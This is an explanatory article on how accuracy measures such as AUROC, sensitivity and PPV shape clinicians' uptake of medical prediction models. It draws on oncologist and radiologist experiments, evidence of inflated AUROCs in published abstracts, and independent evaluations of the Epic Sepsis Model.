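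Some of the doctors might have put specificity first had they seen counts instead of percentages. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 94% finds four or five more cancers, and raising specificity by the same amount spares about 900 women a false alarm. The doctors gave the gain in sensitivity 1.6 times the weight, which amounts to treating one missed cancer as being as bad as roughly 320 false alarms. Perhaps they believe that, since a false alarm in screening often means only more tests, though Hendrix notes that public health researchers worry far more about false positives. But the doctors saw two gains of nine percentage points, which look alike, and may not have thought about how few of the women have cancer.

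Radiologists gave more balanced answers in a similar experiment, *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022). The 66 participants were more interested in a tool with a sensitivity of 94% that marked fewer than 25% of examinations. They may have cared about how many examinations were marked because they would have to check every mark. Between 46% and 60% intended to adopt any tool on offer, and another 26% to 33% were keen on AI but would reject a tool whose features did not suit them. Again the researchers varied the values and features of the tools, so the result is about how good a tool has to be, and how it should work, for radiologists to want it.

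### Better estimates, same decisions

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a prediction is expressed affects what doctors do with it. Fifty-one American oncologists read about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. For each, they estimated survival in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss plans for future care. They then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

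Parikh and colleagues randomised whether a prediction gave a range of months, compared the patient with the doctor's other patients ("a poor prognosis"), or did both. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark based on a published lung cancer index.

| What the oncologist had seen | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| The case only | 54.9% |
| The case and a comparison with other patients | 56.8% |
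| The case and a range of months | 82.3% |
| The case, a range of months and a comparison | 88.2% |

The trial's design partly explains the improvement, because the range of months was centred on the benchmark, so any doctor who copied the algorithm counted as accurate. The trial does show that most of the oncologists were willing to move their estimates towards a number, and that a vague comparison had no effect on them.

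After seeing the prediction, participants changed only 1.3% of their answers about planning future care and 0.7% of those about palliative care. There was little room for change with the poor-prognosis patient, because 94% of participants would already have referred that patient to palliative care. Only 43% would have referred the patient with the good prognosis, although guidelines recommend referral for all three patients, but a prediction of long survival gave the rest no reason to change their minds. With 51 participants, the trial was also too small to detect a modest effect on decisions.

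Participants in this experiment saw predictions in different forms but weren't told how well the algorithm performed, so it can't show whether an AUROC or a PPV would have made doctors trust the algorithm more. Parikh and colleagues suggest that doctors may need evidence that an algorithm is well validated before they change a decision, but the experiment didn't test this. The trial by Ben-Shlomo and colleagues came closer to testing whether the choice of measure affects adoption. The format of a test's accuracy did affect whether doctors said they would treat, but those doctors were interpreting one result, not deciding whether to adopt the test.

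### "Good", "excellent" and the pile-up at 0.8

For researchers, there is stronger evidence that a measure can influence behaviour. Many papers attach a label to the AUROC, and the labels conflict. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, quote three such scales:

| AUROC | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
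| 0.6 to 0.7 | – | Poor | Acceptable |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Acceptable | Fair | Fair |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Excellent | Good | Good |
| Above 0.9 | Outstanding | Excellent | Excellent |

A model with an AUROC of 0.65 can be labelled "poor" or "acceptable", depending on which paper its developers cite. White and colleagues found no scientific basis for the labels' cut-offs, which seem to come from a preference for round numbers. They cite *Interpreting area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (de Hond, Steyerberg and van Calster, 2022), which examined the labels in 58 papers and recommended reporting AUROCs without them.

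The labels also leave out information that matters to a clinic. RMI's AUROC in the ROCkeTS study was "good" or "excellent" on all three scales, although RMI missed more than half the cancers.

White and colleagues suspected that the labels had become targets, and that some researchers reanalyse their data until the AUROC passes one. If so, published AUROCs should be unusually common just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They checked this in several steps:

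1. They ran a program over more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and extracted 306,888 AUROC values from 96,986 of them. About 31% were the ends of confidence intervals, which they analysed separately.
2. They sorted the values into bins 0.01 wide. They left out values with only one decimal place, such as "0.8", because rounding alone would create spikes.
3. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts. Nobody knows what the distribution would look like if every researcher had reported honestly, but there is no reason for it to jump at round numbers.
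4. They subtracted the curve from the actual counts.

The counts exceeded the curve just above all three thresholds and fell short of it just below them. The irregularities amounted to thousands of results.

White and colleagues tested some of the possible innocent explanations. Abstracts often mention a threshold without reporting a result, and the program could mistake the threshold for a result, so they checked hundreds of abstracts by hand. These errors were most common exactly at the thresholds, and removing them would make the jump above each threshold larger. Journals might prefer papers with high AUROCs, but the pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results. This suggests that the pattern comes more from authors than from editors, although authors may also decide not to submit a disappointing model anywhere.

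A researcher can get a model past a performance threshold without committing fraud. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.78 and a test on one random split of the data has a standard error of 0.03. That test has about a 25% chance of giving an AUROC above 0.80. A researcher who tries five splits and reports the best one has up to a 77% chance of passing (somewhat less in practice, because splits of the same data overlap). White and colleagues list other ways to pass, including trying many sets of predictors, dropping patients who are hard to predict, and changing the outcome. They add that some researchers do these things because they believe they are standard practice.

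The method cannot identify which papers are affected. It also covers only abstracts, where authors may report the best of several models and give the full results elsewhere. That would still mislead someone who reads only the abstract.

The pile-ups in AUROC values are probably caused by pass marks, which any measure can acquire, so they are not a reason to replace the AUROC with sensitivity or PPV. White and colleagues did not examine other measures, but say that sensitivity and specificity may have the same problem. Similar pile-ups occur at a p-value of 0.05 and at 0.7 for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a questionnaire is. A reviewer who insists on a sensitivity of 90%, or on a positive net benefit at a threshold the researchers can choose afterwards, would create the same temptation. Fixing the analysis in a published protocol limits this for every measure, though White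 and colleagues note that few researchers register their analyses and that some depart from their protocols.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals can adopt a model widely before anyone outside the company that makes it has published a thorough test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose record system had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, offers a sepsis model that runs inside that system. Hundreds of US hospitals already had the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

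The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a 12% chance of sepsis after an alert, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. At these rates, the model would flag about 190 patients in 1,000 stays and catch about 23 of the 70 with sepsis.

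A hospital could have seen the problem from any of these measures, so the choice among them made little difference. The hospitals lacked an independent result. Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was about how to identify sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

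The timing of the predictions also matters. Kamran and colleagues (2024) studied the model in 77,000 adults at the same hospital system. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then clinicians already suspected sepsis, as they do when they order a lactate test, so an AUROC, sensitivity or PPV calculated over the whole stay would look better than it should.

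*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that independent evaluations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model have found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

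A comparison of the Epic model with three older sepsis scores at five hospitals led to opposite conclusions because the two sides chose different measures. TechTarget, a trade publication, reported that the model had better balanced accuracy at higher thresholds but gave later warnings and missed more cases. According to Becker's, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Epic said that the study showed its model to be the most accurate of those tested, and that the researchers used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers do. Both accounts can be true, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and later warnings.

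Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis. TechTarget describes the change as a response to critical evaluations, but Epic told Becker's that it began work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. That paper therefore cannot have started the revision, though it may have added pressure.

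The new version ranks patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, where the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, or "excellent" to "outstanding" on one of the scales above. The same study found a low PPV and a high alert burden, and recommends that hospitals validate the model locally and find ways to silence some alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) also found many false positives, and their results varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC might think the problem solved, even though its nurses might still be answering many false alerts.

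The systematic review pooled three studies of the sepsis model, with 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair point about the current product, but it also means the first version was in use for years before the evidence on it accumulated.

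Convenience probably explains much of the uptake, since a hospital that already has Epic's record system doesn't need to buy or connect anything else. This fits the Dutch clinicians' high ratings for easy access. It is a guess, though, because none of these reports gives hospitals' reasons for choosing the model or the number that dropped it after 2021.

### Testing whether the measure changes uptake

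None of these studies shows that the choice of performance measure causes doctors or hospitals to adopt or reject a model. To show that, researchers would have to describe the same model with different measures to randomly chosen groups and record who uses it.

The effect of the choice of measure on adoption would be easier to test on a free website such as PREDICT than in hospital purchases, which are rare and depend on price and existing contracts. For the same model, the website's owners could show each new visitor either an AUROC with a calibration plot or the number of patients correctly and wrongly flagged out of 1,000, then count how many return to use the model within three months. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 20% to 25% with 80% power would take about 1,100 visitors per group.

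A flattering measure could lead clinicians to use a bad model, so higher uptake would not be a success in itself. Researchers could check for this in a simulated version of the trial, which would put no patients at risk, by including a model that is worse than the score clinicians already have. A good measure would raise uptake of the better model and lower uptake of the worse one. If uptake of both rose, the measure would be promoting the models without helping clinicians tell which was better.
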